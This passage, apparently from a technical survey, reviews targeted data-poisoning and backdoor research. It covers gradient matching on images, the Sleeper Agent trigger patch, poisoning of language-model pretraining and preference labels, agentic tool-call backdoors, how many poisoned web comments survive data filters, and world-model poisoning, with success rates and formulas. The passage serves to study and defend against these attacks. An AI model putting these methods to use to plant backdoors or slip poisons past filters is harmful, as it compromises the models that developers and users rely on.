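| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Two of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% |

Poisons crafted on a ResNet-18 worked fairly well on MobileNet-V2 but rarely on VGG11, an older design without a ResNet's shortcut connections between layers. Adding more ResNet-18s did not help with VGG11. A mixed ensemble that included two VGG11s raised the success rate on VGG11 to 35%. This shows that one set of poisons can work on several architectures the attacker has prepared for, but it does not show that the poisons will work on an unknown one.

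### ImageNet and a commercial service

On ImageNet, the 2020 attack succeeded in 80% of cases with ε = 8 and 0.05% of the data poisoned. Training on ImageNet takes so long that Geiping and colleagues trained only one victim per case, so the 80% represents eight successes in ten cases.

All the poisons come from the class the attacker wants the network to predict, so poisoning 0.05% of ImageNet alters a larger share of that class than poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so 0.05% of the dataset is about half of an average class, while CIFAR-10 has only ten, so 1% of the dataset is a tenth of a class. A reviewer who looked only at the ImageNet Labradors would find that the attacker had altered roughly half the pictures.

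Attackers who leave images on the web can't be sure the victim will collect them all. To simulate this, the researchers randomly discarded part of the victim's ImageNet data, including poisons. The attack succeeded in all five runs with half of the data gone and in three of five with 70% gone. When the surrogate had also trained on only a random part of the data, the attack succeeded in four and three of five runs, respectively. Five runs are too few to rank these settings, but the attack can succeed without every poison reaching the victim.

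The hardest test was on Google's Cloud AutoML, a system whose internals are hidden and which MetaPoison had also attacked. The researchers uploaded a version of ImageNet with 0.1% of the images poisoned at ε = 32, and the service trained five models on it. They tried only one target, the otter that the attacker wants the network to call a Labrador. "Labrador" was the top prediction in one model and among the top five in all of them. The attack can therefore work on a hidden system, but a test with one target gives little idea of how often it would.

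### Several targets at once

An attacker may want to change more than one prediction. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 16, Geiping and colleagues computed a single set of poisons for up to 16 randomly chosen target examples from the same class. The last column shows the success rate multiplied by the number of targets.

| Target examples | Poisoning fraction | Success per target | Average number of targets changed |
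|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 90% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1% | 65% | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1% | 36% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4% | 65% | 2.6 |
| 4 | 6% | 46% | 1.9 |
| 8 | 4% | 26% | 2.1 |
| 16 | 4% | 18% | 2.9 |

With a fixed fraction of the data poisoned, the success rate per target fell quickly as the number of targets rose. Increasing the fraction in proportion to the number of targets did not fully make up for this. The success rate was 90% for one target with 1% of the data poisoned, but 65% for four targets with 4% poisoned. Raising the fraction further to 6% seems to have made the attack less effective, and the paper doesn't explain why.

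Geometry accounts for some of the loss. The poisons now have to match the average of several adversarial gradients. If $T$ gradients have equal lengths and are at right angles to one another, the cosine between their average and each one is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}$$

If the targets' adversarial gradients are orthogonal and equal in length, a poison gradient that perfectly matches their average has an alignment of only 0.5 with each of four targets, and 0.25 with each of 16. Real adversarial gradients for images of the same class probably overlap more. The more they overlap, the less alignment an attacker loses by adding targets, so a large group of similar targets may be easier to attack than a small group of unrelated ones.

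### Sleeper Agent

All of a backdoor's targets contain the same trigger. In 2021, Souri and colleagues used gradient matching to plant a backdoor, in an attack they called Sleeper Agent. Their trigger was a colourful patch that covered about 6% of a CIFAR-10 image. To compute the adversarial gradient, they pasted the patch onto images from one class, such as dogs, and averaged the gradients those images would have with the label "cat". They then altered real cat pictures, within the bound ε, until the pictures' gradients pointed in the same direction as that average.

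The patch never appears in the training data, so searching the data for it would find nothing. After training, the attacker pastes the patch onto new pictures of dogs. The attack success rate is the share of these pictures that the network labels "cat".

The simplest version of the attack, with the patch always in the bottom-right corner, succeeded 19% of the time on ResNet-18 with ε = 16 and 1% of the data poisoned. Placing the patch at random positions raised this to 34%. With random positions, choosing the images with the largest gradients alone gave 63%, retraining the surrogate alone gave 59%, and doing both gave 85%. The combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains, which suggests that the two steps correct different weaknesses. Accuracy on ordinary images was 92.2%, compared with 92.3% for a clean network.

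Souri and colleagues also varied the number of poisons and the bound separately, which shows the trade-off more clearly than the 2020 figures do.

| Poisons, at ε = 16 | Attack success | ε, with 500 poisons | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25% | 8 | 37% |
| 100 | 50% | 10 | 56% |
| 250 | 72% | 12 | 63% |
| 400 | 81% | 14 | 78% |
| 500 | 85% | 16 | 85% |

Halving the number of poisons from 500 reduced the attack's success rate by 13 points, while halving ε reduced it by 48. The ranking of images by gradient may explain part of the difference, but *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, which describes no such ranking, also found that ε had more influence than the fraction of data poisoned. Its attack still worked reasonably well with 0.2% of the data poisoned, but not with ε below 8. A strict limit on visible change hinders these attacks more than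 a strict limit on the number of poisoned images.

Attackers who did not know the victim's architecture had less success. Poisons from a ResNet-18 succeeded 29% of the time on MobileNet-V2 and 32% on VGG11. Poisons from mixed ensembles that left out the victim's architecture succeeded more often, at 42% on MobileNet-V2, 55% on VGG11 and 63% on ResNet-18. These attacks were tested against an unfamiliar network, unlike the mixed ensemble in the 2020 benchmark.

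On ImageNet, attacks with 500 poisons succeeded 44% of the time at ε = 16 and 28% at ε = 8. Accuracy on ordinary images was 67.8% for the poisoned ResNet-18 and 69.8% for the clean one. A two-point drop might attract attention, but the clean network may have been downloaded and trained with a different recipe, which could explain some of the gap.

Drawing poisons from all ten CIFAR-10 classes weakens the attack, but using more poisons can partly make up for this. This version of the attack succeeded 67% of the time at a poison fraction of 3%, compared with 42% at 1%.

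The attack's success varies widely between pairs of classes. In most trials of the full attack on CIFAR-10, the model gave the attacker's label to more than 95% of the patched images, so a minority of much weaker trials must have pulled the average down to 85%. Souri and colleagues suggest that success varies because some classes contain large objects that still dominate the picture when the patch is present.

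### Objects seen from new angles

In the attack on luggage screening that Geiping and colleagues imagined, the suitcase would go through the scanner at an angle the attacker had not photographed, whereas the 2020 experiments tested the exact image the attacker had used. *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* measured the effect of viewing angle using photographs of 20 cars, each shot from about 100 angles. Poisons computed from one photograph mostly worked only on views from similar angles.

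They then gave the attacker ten photographs of a car and tested the victims on the rest. They also changed the objective to match the size of the adversarial gradient as well as its direction. The new loss multiplies the squared Euclidean distance between the two gradients by the original matching loss:

$$\lVert g_{\text{poison}} - \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} \rVert^2 \cdot \big(1 - \cos(g_{\text{poison}}, \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}})\big)$$

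Poisons that match only the direction of the adversarial gradient may push the model too weakly to outweigh the clean data. A longer gradient pushes harder, and the effect also extends to images with similar adversarial gradients, such as other views of the same car.

The table compares the objectives. The CIFAR-10 experiments used a poison fraction of 1% and ε = 16. The ImageNet experiment, on a subset of 100 classes, used 0.5% and ε = 8. The surrogate and victim models had the same architecture.

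| Victim | Success, direction only | Success, direction and size |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 30% | 76% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 75% | 84% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 82% | 90% |
| MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-10 | 67% | 82% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet subset | 48% | 56% |

The average gain on CIFAR-10 was 19.5 percentage points, but much of that came from the small convolutional network. The average gain on the other three networks was about 11 points. This fits the 2020 finding that matching by Euclidean distance works better than matching direction in narrow networks.

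An attack on dozens of views of a car succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 18% for the attack on 16 unrelated images. This supports the idea that similar targets are easier to attack together, although the attack on cars also used a different objective and retrained its surrogate. Results for a more varied group also support this idea. The attack used on cars succeeded 71% of the time on ResNet-18 when the targets were photographs of a bird species, which differ from one another more than views of one car do.

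The researchers also photographed five everyday objects, including a cup and a keyboard, in two scenes with different backgrounds and lighting. When the attacker had 20 photographs of each object, 55% of the remaining photographs received the attacker's label in tests on the ImageNet subset. The rate was 100% on the full ImageNet dataset, but a single trial is too little evidence for a general rate.

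For single images, the improvement is less certain. On the 2020 benchmark, matching size as well as direction raised success from 45% to 52% on ResNet-18 and from 36% to 42% on MobileNet-V2. With 100 cases, differences of this size could be due to chance. The increase from 8% to 20% on VGG11 is more convincing. Retraining the surrogate, which had helped Sleeper Agent so much, lowered success on ResNet-18 from 52% to 38%, and the researchers do not settle on a reason.

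#### When the attacker guesses wrong

The car experiments also suggest that the weak transfer to VGG11 in 2020 was partly due to the choice of surrogate. Poisons made with a ResNet-18 succeeded on only 17% of the photographs when the victim was VGG11 and 10% when it was LeViT-384, a network that uses attention layers. Poisons made with VGG11 succeeded on 80% against ResNet-18, 61% against LeViT-384 and 41% against a version of Swin V2, which also uses attention. Keeping the architecture secret is therefore not a dependable protection, although all of these victims trained on small CIFAR-10 images.

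A wrong guess about data augmentation can also weaken the attack. When the attacker simulated augmentation and the victim used it, the combined objective succeeded 90% of the time on ResNet-18. The success rate fell to 63% when only the victim used it and to 34% when only the attacker simulated it. Processing that the attacker has not planned for can weaken the attack far more. Compressing all the training images as JPEGs reduced the success rate to 0.07%, though it also lowered the network's accuracy from 92% to 84%.

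### Easy and hard targets

Even under identical settings, success varies widely from one target example to another. Xu, Lu and colleagues measured this variation in *Not All Samples Are Equal* (2025; revised in 2026 as *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*) and asked whether a defender could predict it without running any attack. They ran 900 attacks, which tried to get each of 100 CIFAR-10 airplane test images misclassified as each of the nine other classes, and tested each attack on eight victim models. The average success rate was 79%, but few attacks were near it. About 59% succeeded on all eight victims, while 17% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

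#### Prediction accuracy during clean training

Their simplest measure of difficulty is how consistently a network recognises the image during ordinary training. They train $M$ clean networks for $N$ epochs each, check the prediction for the image at every epoch, and compute the share of these predictions that are correct:

$$\text{EPA} = \frac{\text{number of correct predictions}}{M \times N}$$

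If an image's ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) is near 1, networks learn the image early and do not forget it, so Xu and colleagues expected such images to be hard to poison.

To test this, they attacked the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each CIFAR-10 class, which required training 72,000 victim models. For airplanes, the success rate was 47% on the high-EPA images and 94% on the low-EPA ones. The success rate was also higher on the low-EPA images in every other class.

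The easiest targets make the attack look stronger than it is, because clean networks often misclassify them anyway. Clean networks recognised one car in the paper only 3% of the time (an EPA of 0.03). The attack succeeded 99% of the time on this car, compared with 22% on another car that clean networks recognised 99.9% of the time (an EPA of 0.999).

EPA separates the extremes well but predicts poorly for typical images. Among 200 randomly chosen airplanes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.14, so it explained about 2% of the variation. The finished network's confidence cannot replace EPA as a predictor. In one test, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on a high-EPA group and 91% of the time on a group with slightly lower EPA, even though the second group had higher final confidence.

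A defender also needs the correct label to compute EPA. The 2026 revision adds a version that uses the network's most frequent prediction instead, but its correlation with success was even weaker, at −0.10.

#### Measures that depend on the wanted label

EPA gives an image the same score whatever label the attacker wants, but an airplane may be easier to get misclassified as a ship than as a frog. The other two measures depend on the target label. The first is the poisoning distance described earlier, the size of the single step that flips the prediction. The second is Lu and colleagues' threshold for the minimum poisoning fraction, computed at the parameters reached by that step. A larger value of either should mean a harder attack.

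Xu and colleagues compared the easiest and hardest wanted labels for each class of target. For airplanes, attacks succeeded 57% of the time with the hardest label and 74% with the easiest, and the average poisoning distances were 0.119 and 0.105, respectively. The distance and the minimum fraction each ranked the two labels correctly for eight of the ten classes, and both ranked them incorrectly for horses. The differences between the averages were usually smaller than the spread among images, so neither measure is reliable for a single image. Within groups of images with similar EPA, however, both separated easy from hard attacks better than EPA did.

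The average minimum fractions in this comparison were all below 0.35%, while the attacker used 1%. These minimums are useful for ranking attacks, but a defender can't use them to determine how much poisoned data is safe, because they apply to one particular set of parameters.

#### Whether more poisons can overcome a hard target

In another experiment, Xu and colleagues took ten easy and ten hard targets and varied the share of training data they poisoned. On the easy targets, the attack succeeded 100% of the time with 1% of the data poisoned and 70% with 0.1%. On the hard targets, it succeeded 64% of the time at 1%, 78% at 2% and 73% at 5%. Poisoning 5% of the data therefore worked about as well on hard targets as poisoning 0.1% did on easy ones, a 50-fold difference in poisoned data.

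Xu and colleagues recommend that researchers report results on the hardest targets, because average success rates overstate what an attack can do against them. Those results are the relevant ones for an attacker who needs one particular image misclassified. But an attacker who can choose among many images will pick an easy one, so the average understates the risk for a defender who has to protect them all.

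How well EPA predicts attack success also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, it worked even better with VGG-13 than with ResNet-18. For two labels chosen by the attacker, the VGG-13 attack succeeded 9% and 22% of the time on high-EPA targets, and 100% of the time on low-EPA targets for both labels. On TinyImageNet, with 0.05% of the data poisoned, low-EPA targets were the hardest to attack, with success rates of 25% and 53%, compared with 66% and 78% on high-EPA targets. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, since TinyImageNet has only 500 training images per class and the model's predictions fluctuate during training. A defender with a similar dataset could not rely on EPA to decide which images to protect first.

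## Poisoning text and preference data

An attacker can't change a word slightly, the way they can brighten a pixel by a few steps. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and represent each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. Replacing one token with another makes a large jump between embeddings, so the perturbation bound ε has no counterpart in text, and the first-order estimate that guides an image attacker becomes unreliable. Trying every sequence is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens allows about $10^{1201}$ sequences of 256 tokens.

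An attacker could instead limit the number of replaced tokens, but changing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The optimiser's output also tends to look like gibberish if it can use any tokens, because nothing constrains the text to be grammatical.

### Matching the gradient of a secret sequence

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, June 2025) solved the first of these problems but not the second. It applied gradient matching to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. The stated purpose is to protect data by letting the owner of a dataset prove later that someone trained a model on it. The owner invents a secret prompt $x^s$ and a secret response $y^s$, both made of random tokens. A model trained on the dataset should continue the prompt with the response, and no other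 model should.

The owner could simply insert the secret sequence into the data, but a developer can stop a model from repeating its training text word for word. Bouaziz and colleagues therefore keep the secret out of the data. They craft other sequences $x^p$ whose gradient points in the same direction as the secret's, which means maximising

$$\cos\Big(\nabla_\theta\big[-\log p_\theta(y^s \mid x^s)\big],\; \nabla_\theta\big[-\log p_\theta(x^p)\big]\Big)$$

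This is the objective from *Witches' Brew*, with the secret sequence in place of the mislabelled target example.

To make the tokens adjustable, they temporarily replace each one with a set of probabilities, one for every token in the vocabulary. The surrogate model receives the average of all the embeddings, weighted by these probabilities. If a position is 70% "river" and 30% "road", for example, its input is

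$$0.7\, e_{\text{river}} + 0.3\, e_{\text{road}}$$

Probabilities can change by small amounts, so the optimiser can follow a gradient again. At the end, the researchers draw one token for each position according to its probabilities. Some of the alignment may be lost at this step because the optimisation used mixtures of tokens, not single tokens. They reduce this mismatch by adding random noise during the optimisation, which makes the mixtures behave more like drawn tokens.

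#### Testing for the secret

The victim models had 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The two smaller ones trained from scratch on 5 billion tokens and the largest on 10 billion. In the main comparison with other methods, poisons made up 0.003% of the tokens, or 150,000 out of 5 billion. The method still had an effect at 0.001%, and Bouaziz and colleagues never needed more than 0.005%. Scores on standard benchmarks were about the same with and without the poisons.

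To test a suspect model, the owner enters the secret prompt and checks whether each token of the secret response is among the model's $\ell$ most likely next tokens. Because the owner drew the response at random from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, a model that never trained on the data has a chance of exactly $\ell/V$ of passing each check. The number of passes then follows a binomial distribution, which gives the probability of doing at least as well by luck (the p-value). With four secrets, each with a one-token response, and $\ell = 20$, the chance of passing all four checks is

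$$\left(\frac{20}{49{,}136}\right)^4 \approx 2.7 \times 10^{-14}$$

That agrees with the lowest p-value for the 360-million-parameter model, about $10^{-14}$. A simpler backdoor, which only taught the model to associate individual tokens of the prompt and response, reached $10^{-4}$ at best. The p-value for the largest model, with four responses of five tokens each, was about $10^{-55}$. By the binomial formula, this means about 17 of the 20 tokens were among the model's top 20 guesses.

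These tiny p-values rule out coincidence, but they do not measure how strongly the model learned the secret, since a token can pass the check without being the model's first choice. They can also make small differences look large. When Bouaziz and colleagues poisoned the smallest model using surrogates of each of the three sizes, the p-values were about $8 \times 10^{-4}$, $2 \times 10^{-7}$ and $3 \times 10^{-11}$. They concluded that larger surrogates make better poisons. According to the formula, these values correspond to passing one, two and three of the four checks, so the conclusion rests on a difference of one secret at each step.

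#### What a filter would do

The poisons are easy to find. They are strings of unrelated words and fragments, and an off-the-shelf text-quality classifier rated all of them low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues also measured their perplexity, which is roughly how many tokens a language model is choosing between at each step. They report an average of 8.6 and a minimum of 6.2, and conclude that a perplexity filter would catch the poisons too. But they give no figure for ordinary text, which could also have a perplexity of 8.6. The reported number may be a natural logarithm, in which case the perplexity would be about 5,400, a more plausible value for text this garbled.

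Later papers have described the poisons as harder to filter than they are. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) cites the work as evidence that benign-looking data can produce malicious behaviour. The poisons do not look benign, although a search for the secret would find nothing because the data does not contain it.

A developer who filters for quality would delete the owner's proof along with other low-quality text, so a negative test does not show that the developer did not use the dataset. The owner must also add the poisons before publishing the data, know the developer's tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens), and be able to train a language model as a surrogate. Bouaziz and colleagues acknowledge that the same method could plant harmful behaviour, though they tested only harmless secrets.

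### Flipping preferences

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model on human preferences. Each record contains a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response a person preferred. An attacker who can change these labels only has to choose which ones to flip, and doesn't have to write any text that might read unnaturally.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study this choice for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains the model to make preferred responses more likely than rejected ones. They assume a log-linear model, in which fixed features $\psi(s, a)$ describe response $a$ to prompt $s$, and the probability of the response is proportional to $e^{\psi(s,a)\cdot\theta}$. For record $i$, let $\Delta\psi_i$ be the difference between the features of the two responses, and let the label $o_i$ be +1 if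 the person preferred the first and −1 if the second. The loss is

$$\ell_i(\theta) = \log\big(1 + e^{-t_i}\big), \qquad t_i = o_i\,\beta\,\Delta\psi_i \cdot (\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ are the parameters before fine-tuning and $\beta$ is a constant chosen by the developer. With $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$, the gradients before and after a flip are

$$g_i = -\,o_i\,\beta\,\sigma(-t_i)\,\Delta\psi_i, \qquad \tilde{g}_i = o_i\,\beta\,\sigma(t_i)\,\Delta\psi_i$$

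Both depend on the current parameters through $t_i$. But $\sigma(t) + \sigma(-t) = 1$, so their difference does not:

$$v_i = \tilde{g}_i - g_i = o_i\,\beta\,\Delta\psi_i$$

Each flip therefore shifts the gradient by the same vector throughout training, so the attacker knows the shift exactly at every step. An image attacker, by contrast, has to hope that an alignment computed on the surrogate will last as the victim's parameters change.

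The attacker picks a target model $\theta^\dagger$ and computes the gradient $g^\dagger$ of the clean training loss there. As in the attacks of Lu and colleagues, the poisons have to cancel this gradient, so the set $\mathcal{F}$ of flipped records must satisfy

$$\sum_{i \in \mathcal{F}} v_i = -g^\dagger$$

The loss penalizes moving away from $\theta_{\text{ref}}$, which ensures that it has only one minimum. Training therefore ends at the target if the flips exactly cancel the gradient there. If they cancel it only approximately, training ends near the target, at a distance of at most the size of the remaining gradient divided by a constant that measures the curvature of the loss.

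#### An example with three vectors

Suppose the wanted shift $-g^\dagger$ is (1, 1), $\beta$ is 1, and the attacker can flip three records with shifts $v_1 = (1, 0.2)$, $v_2 = (0, 0.8)$ and $v_3 = (0.7, 0.6)$.

| Records flipped | Total shift | Distance from (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 1.41 |
| 1 | (1, 0.2) | 0.80 |
| 2 | (0, 0.8) | 1.02 |
| 3 | (0.7, 0.6) | 0.50 |
| 1 and 2 | (1, 1) | 0 |
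| 1 and 3 | (1.7, 0.8) | 0.73 |
| 2 and 3 | (0.7, 1.4) | 0.50 |
| All three | (1.7, 1.6) | 0.92 |

Only flipping records 1 and 2 works exactly. With three records, the attacker can check all eight combinations, but each additional record doubles the number of combinations. Yang and colleagues note that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently.

They propose two shortcuts. One repeatedly flips the record whose shift best matches the direction of what is still missing. In the example it would choose record 3 first, because $v_3$ points almost exactly toward (1, 1), then record 2, and end up 0.5 away from the goal. Yang and colleagues prove that this greedy method finds the right flips when the shifts point in sufficiently different directions. If $\mu$ is the largest absolute cosine between any two shifts, $b$ and $B$ are the lengths of the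 shortest and longest, and the right answer has $K$ flips, the condition for an exact solution is

$$\mu < \frac{b}{(2K - 1)\,B}$$

In the example $\mu$ is 0.87 and the right-hand side is 0.26, so the guarantee does not apply.

The other shortcut treats the problem as a search for nearby points on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. It minimises the squared distance from the desired shift plus a penalty for each flip. If the penalty is small enough, the solution that minimises this sum is also an exact attack with the fewest flips. The proof applies to the true minimum, which the algorithm used in practice only approximates.

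For defenders, the more useful results are limits that hold for every algorithm. With features of length at most 1, no flip can shift the gradient by more than $2\beta$, so an exact attack needs at least

$$\frac{\lVert g^\dagger \rVert}{2\beta}$$

flips. In the example this gives 0.71, which rules out only an attack with no flips. A sharper test shows that $K$ flips cannot be enough if

$$\lVert g^\dagger \rVert^2 > B^2\big(K + \mu K(K - 1)\big)$$

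For $K = 1$ this means that one flip fails whenever the wanted shift is longer than every available one. Here the wanted shift has length 1.41 and the available ones have length at most 1.02, so the attacker needs at least two flips. Such a test can rule out an exact attack with a given number of flips, but it cannot prove that one exists.

#### Seven flips out of fifty

Yang and colleagues tested the attacks on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, using a log-linear model on top of features from a small, fixed language model. On a subset of 50 records, the greedy and lattice methods both recovered all seven label flips in the planted solution. The greedy method took about 0.14 milliseconds and the lattice method took 0.7 seconds. Retraining on the altered labels changed the model's response probabilities by a total of 0.224 compared with training on clean labels.

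The researchers chose the seven records at random, computed the shift that flipping them would cause, and tested whether the algorithms could find them again. A solution with seven flips was therefore certain to exist, so the test doesn't show how few flips a harmful goal would need. They repeated the test with ten planted flips among 401 records, where the greedy method did better on a subset whose shifts pointed in more varied directions. In these tests, picking some of the wrong records hardly changed the final model, so recovering the planted flips is a poor measure of how much an attack achieves.

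The result also does not carry over directly to full language models. When training adjusts the features as well, the shift a flip causes depends on the current parameters, and Yang and colleagues show that the condition then holds only locally, at the target model. They did not test whether anyone would notice the flips. Quality filters would miss them because the text is unchanged. People often disagree about which response is better, so a reviewer could mistake a flip for an honest opinion. A detector for fine-tuning data would have to look for labels that conflict with the rest of the dataset.

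### Counts and fractions

For a fixed target model, the number of flips an attacker needs generally grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. The loss is a sum over all records, so doubling the number of similar records roughly doubles $g^\dagger$ and the lower limit on flips. Some backdoors don't follow this pattern.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues reported the largest pretraining experiments on poisoning up to that time. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, they trained every model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for compute-efficient training, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, regardless of the dataset's size.

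The researchers put examples of the backdoor behaviour openly in the training data rather than using gradient matching. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A backdoored model writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the output by more than 50.

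The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. To separate the effects of model size and amount of data, the researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and the number of poisoned documents still determined whether the attack succeeded.

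Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset contained 1,000 or 100,000 examples.

The difference from preference flipping probably arises because clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to oppose the behaviour. Every clean preference record, however, can pull a model away from a target that contradicts it. If so, the total amount of data is a poor measure of safety, because doubling the clean text may add no protection and may also give attackers more places to insert poisoned text.

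#### How far the number 250 applies

The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends on what the model is meant to learn. *SilentCall* (September 2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, with a backdoor that makes an AI agent secretly call a software tool. No run with fewer than 750 poisons produced a working backdoor, even when those poisons made up 49% of the data. Success became common at about 1,000 poisons. Again, success depended on the count rather than the fraction, but the attacker needed far more than the 50 to 90 examples that taught GPT-3.5 to switch languages.

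*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) reports a harder case. With 2,500 or 50,000 poisoned documents in a 100-billion-token pretraining set, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after the final stage of training, even though a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. At ten times the higher poisoning rate, it worked on 20%. Each setting had only one training run, but some backdoors clearly need more than 250 documents.

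Later training can also weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues took a 6.9-billion-parameter model that had learned the language switch in pretraining and fine-tuned it on German questions with English answers. The attack success rate fell almost to zero. Similar training on about 100 examples brought the rate below 30% for GPT-3.5. These examples taught nearly the opposite of the planted behaviour, so a developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted may get a weaker result. Both tests simplified the training that developers use to make models safe.

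Whether the poisoned documents would escape detection also remained open. Souly and colleagues placed them directly into the training data without running them through the filters that developers apply to web text. The documents contained hundreds of random tokens in a row, which should be easy to recognise. The experiments show how few poisoned documents are enough once they are in the training set, but they did not test how many would get into it.

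### How much injected text survives filtering

Graf and colleagues estimated this in July 2026 for one route into the data, the comment sections of ordinary websites. They used archived pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much pretraining data, and posted nothing on real sites. They replaced existing comments with short poisoned texts, then ran the pages through the published filters for Dolma 3, an open training set.

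| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment remains when software extracts the text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and similar features | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |

Each share applies to what remains after the stage before. The last three combine to 5.5%, so the overall rate is

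$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.13\%$$

(The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.) An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages at this rate to get 250 poisoned pages into the final data. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million, which they consider feasible with automated posting.

The estimate could be too high or too low. It may be too high because it includes attempts on pages without comments, which an attacker could skip. About 4% of comments already on a page remain after the later stages, so an attacker would need only about 6,300 successful posts for 250 to remain. The estimate may be too low because fewer than a quarter of the pages with comment sections accepted comments without an account, and the study did not measure how many posts moderators or spam filters would remove. The comments also averaged fewer than 40 words, while the documents of Souly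 and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments may be a much weaker attack than 250 documents.

The filters removed most pages but were not good at distinguishing poisoned pages from unpoisoned ones. They score whole pages, so a short comment usually passes or fails with the article above it. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for poisoned pages. Using a language model to rewrite the poisoned comments over several rounds, with feedback from the filters, did not significantly increase the pass rate.

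#### Natural and unnatural poisons

The form of the text mattered much more when Graf and colleagues had a language model rewrite the documents in cleaner prose, as some developers do with web pages before training. Gibberish responses survived in 1.2% of documents, while fluent claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3%. A jailbreak backdoor, meant to make a model answer harmful requests, kept its trigger in only 6.7%. Rewriting would therefore probably remove most of the gibberish documents from the 2025 experiments, and the unnatural sequences that gradient matching produces for text would probably survive no more often.

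The fluent claims had a weaker effect on finished models. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data containing such claims and measured how often they favoured the attacker's choice in a comparison. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the largest model favoured it 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After ordinary instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. The poisoned text still looked like chat transcripts, and when the researchers removed the speaker labels to make it more natural, the difference after tuning disappeared in the largest model.

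## Poisoning a learned world model

An attacker who poisons text has to replace whole tokens or flip whole labels. World models train on numbers, so small changes are possible again, and the attacker can make them directly to the training target, the recorded next state. In June 2026, Hu and colleagues used gradient matching this way in SWAAP, which they believe is the first data poisoning attack on the learned dynamics of a deep world model. SWAAP lowered performance on all twelve of their main tasks, by between 4% and 25%, but the evidence that it is hard to detect is weaker.

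### Planning with a world model

A world model $P_\psi$, with parameters $\psi$, takes a state $s$ and an action $a$ and predicts the next state. An agent can use it to compare actions before taking one. SWAAP mainly attacked the agent from *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023), which was designed for continuous control, such as moving the joints of a simulated body. The agent's encoder turns each observation into a latent state $z$, a list of 512 numbers in these experiments. The world model predicts the next latent state, and other parts of the network predict the reward $R$ for each step and the total reward $Q$ expected from a given point onward.

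To choose an action, the planner samples 512 sequences of three actions, runs each one through the world model, and gives it the score

$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(z_h, a_h) + \gamma^H Q(z_H, a_H)$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and $\gamma$, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The planner then samples again around the best sequences. After several rounds it executes only the first action of a good sequence, observes the result, and starts over.

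Since the planner only compares scores, some prediction errors do no harm. Suppose stepping left would move a robot forward by 1.0 metres and stepping right by 1.2. If the model overestimates both by 0.5, the planner still chooses right. If the model predicts 1.15 for left and 1.05 for right, each error is only 0.15, but the planner wrongly chooses left.

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, found that a world model's one-step prediction accuracy does not always correlate with how well an agent using it performs. Two papers from autumn 2026 measured this relationship more precisely. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested 55 models in a small grid world where an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The rank correlation between total prediction error and success was only −0.25, but it was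 −0.84 when they counted only errors in the variables that matter for the task. Two models whose total errors differed by 1% succeeded 97% and 37% of the time.

In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) compared many action sequences from the same starting state. They split the prediction error into a part common to all the sequences and a part that differs between them. The common part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, correcting only the differing part improved the ranking of actions more than correcting only the common part, even though it left more error overall. In a separate test with another model, correcting the common part helped the ranking more on two tasks.

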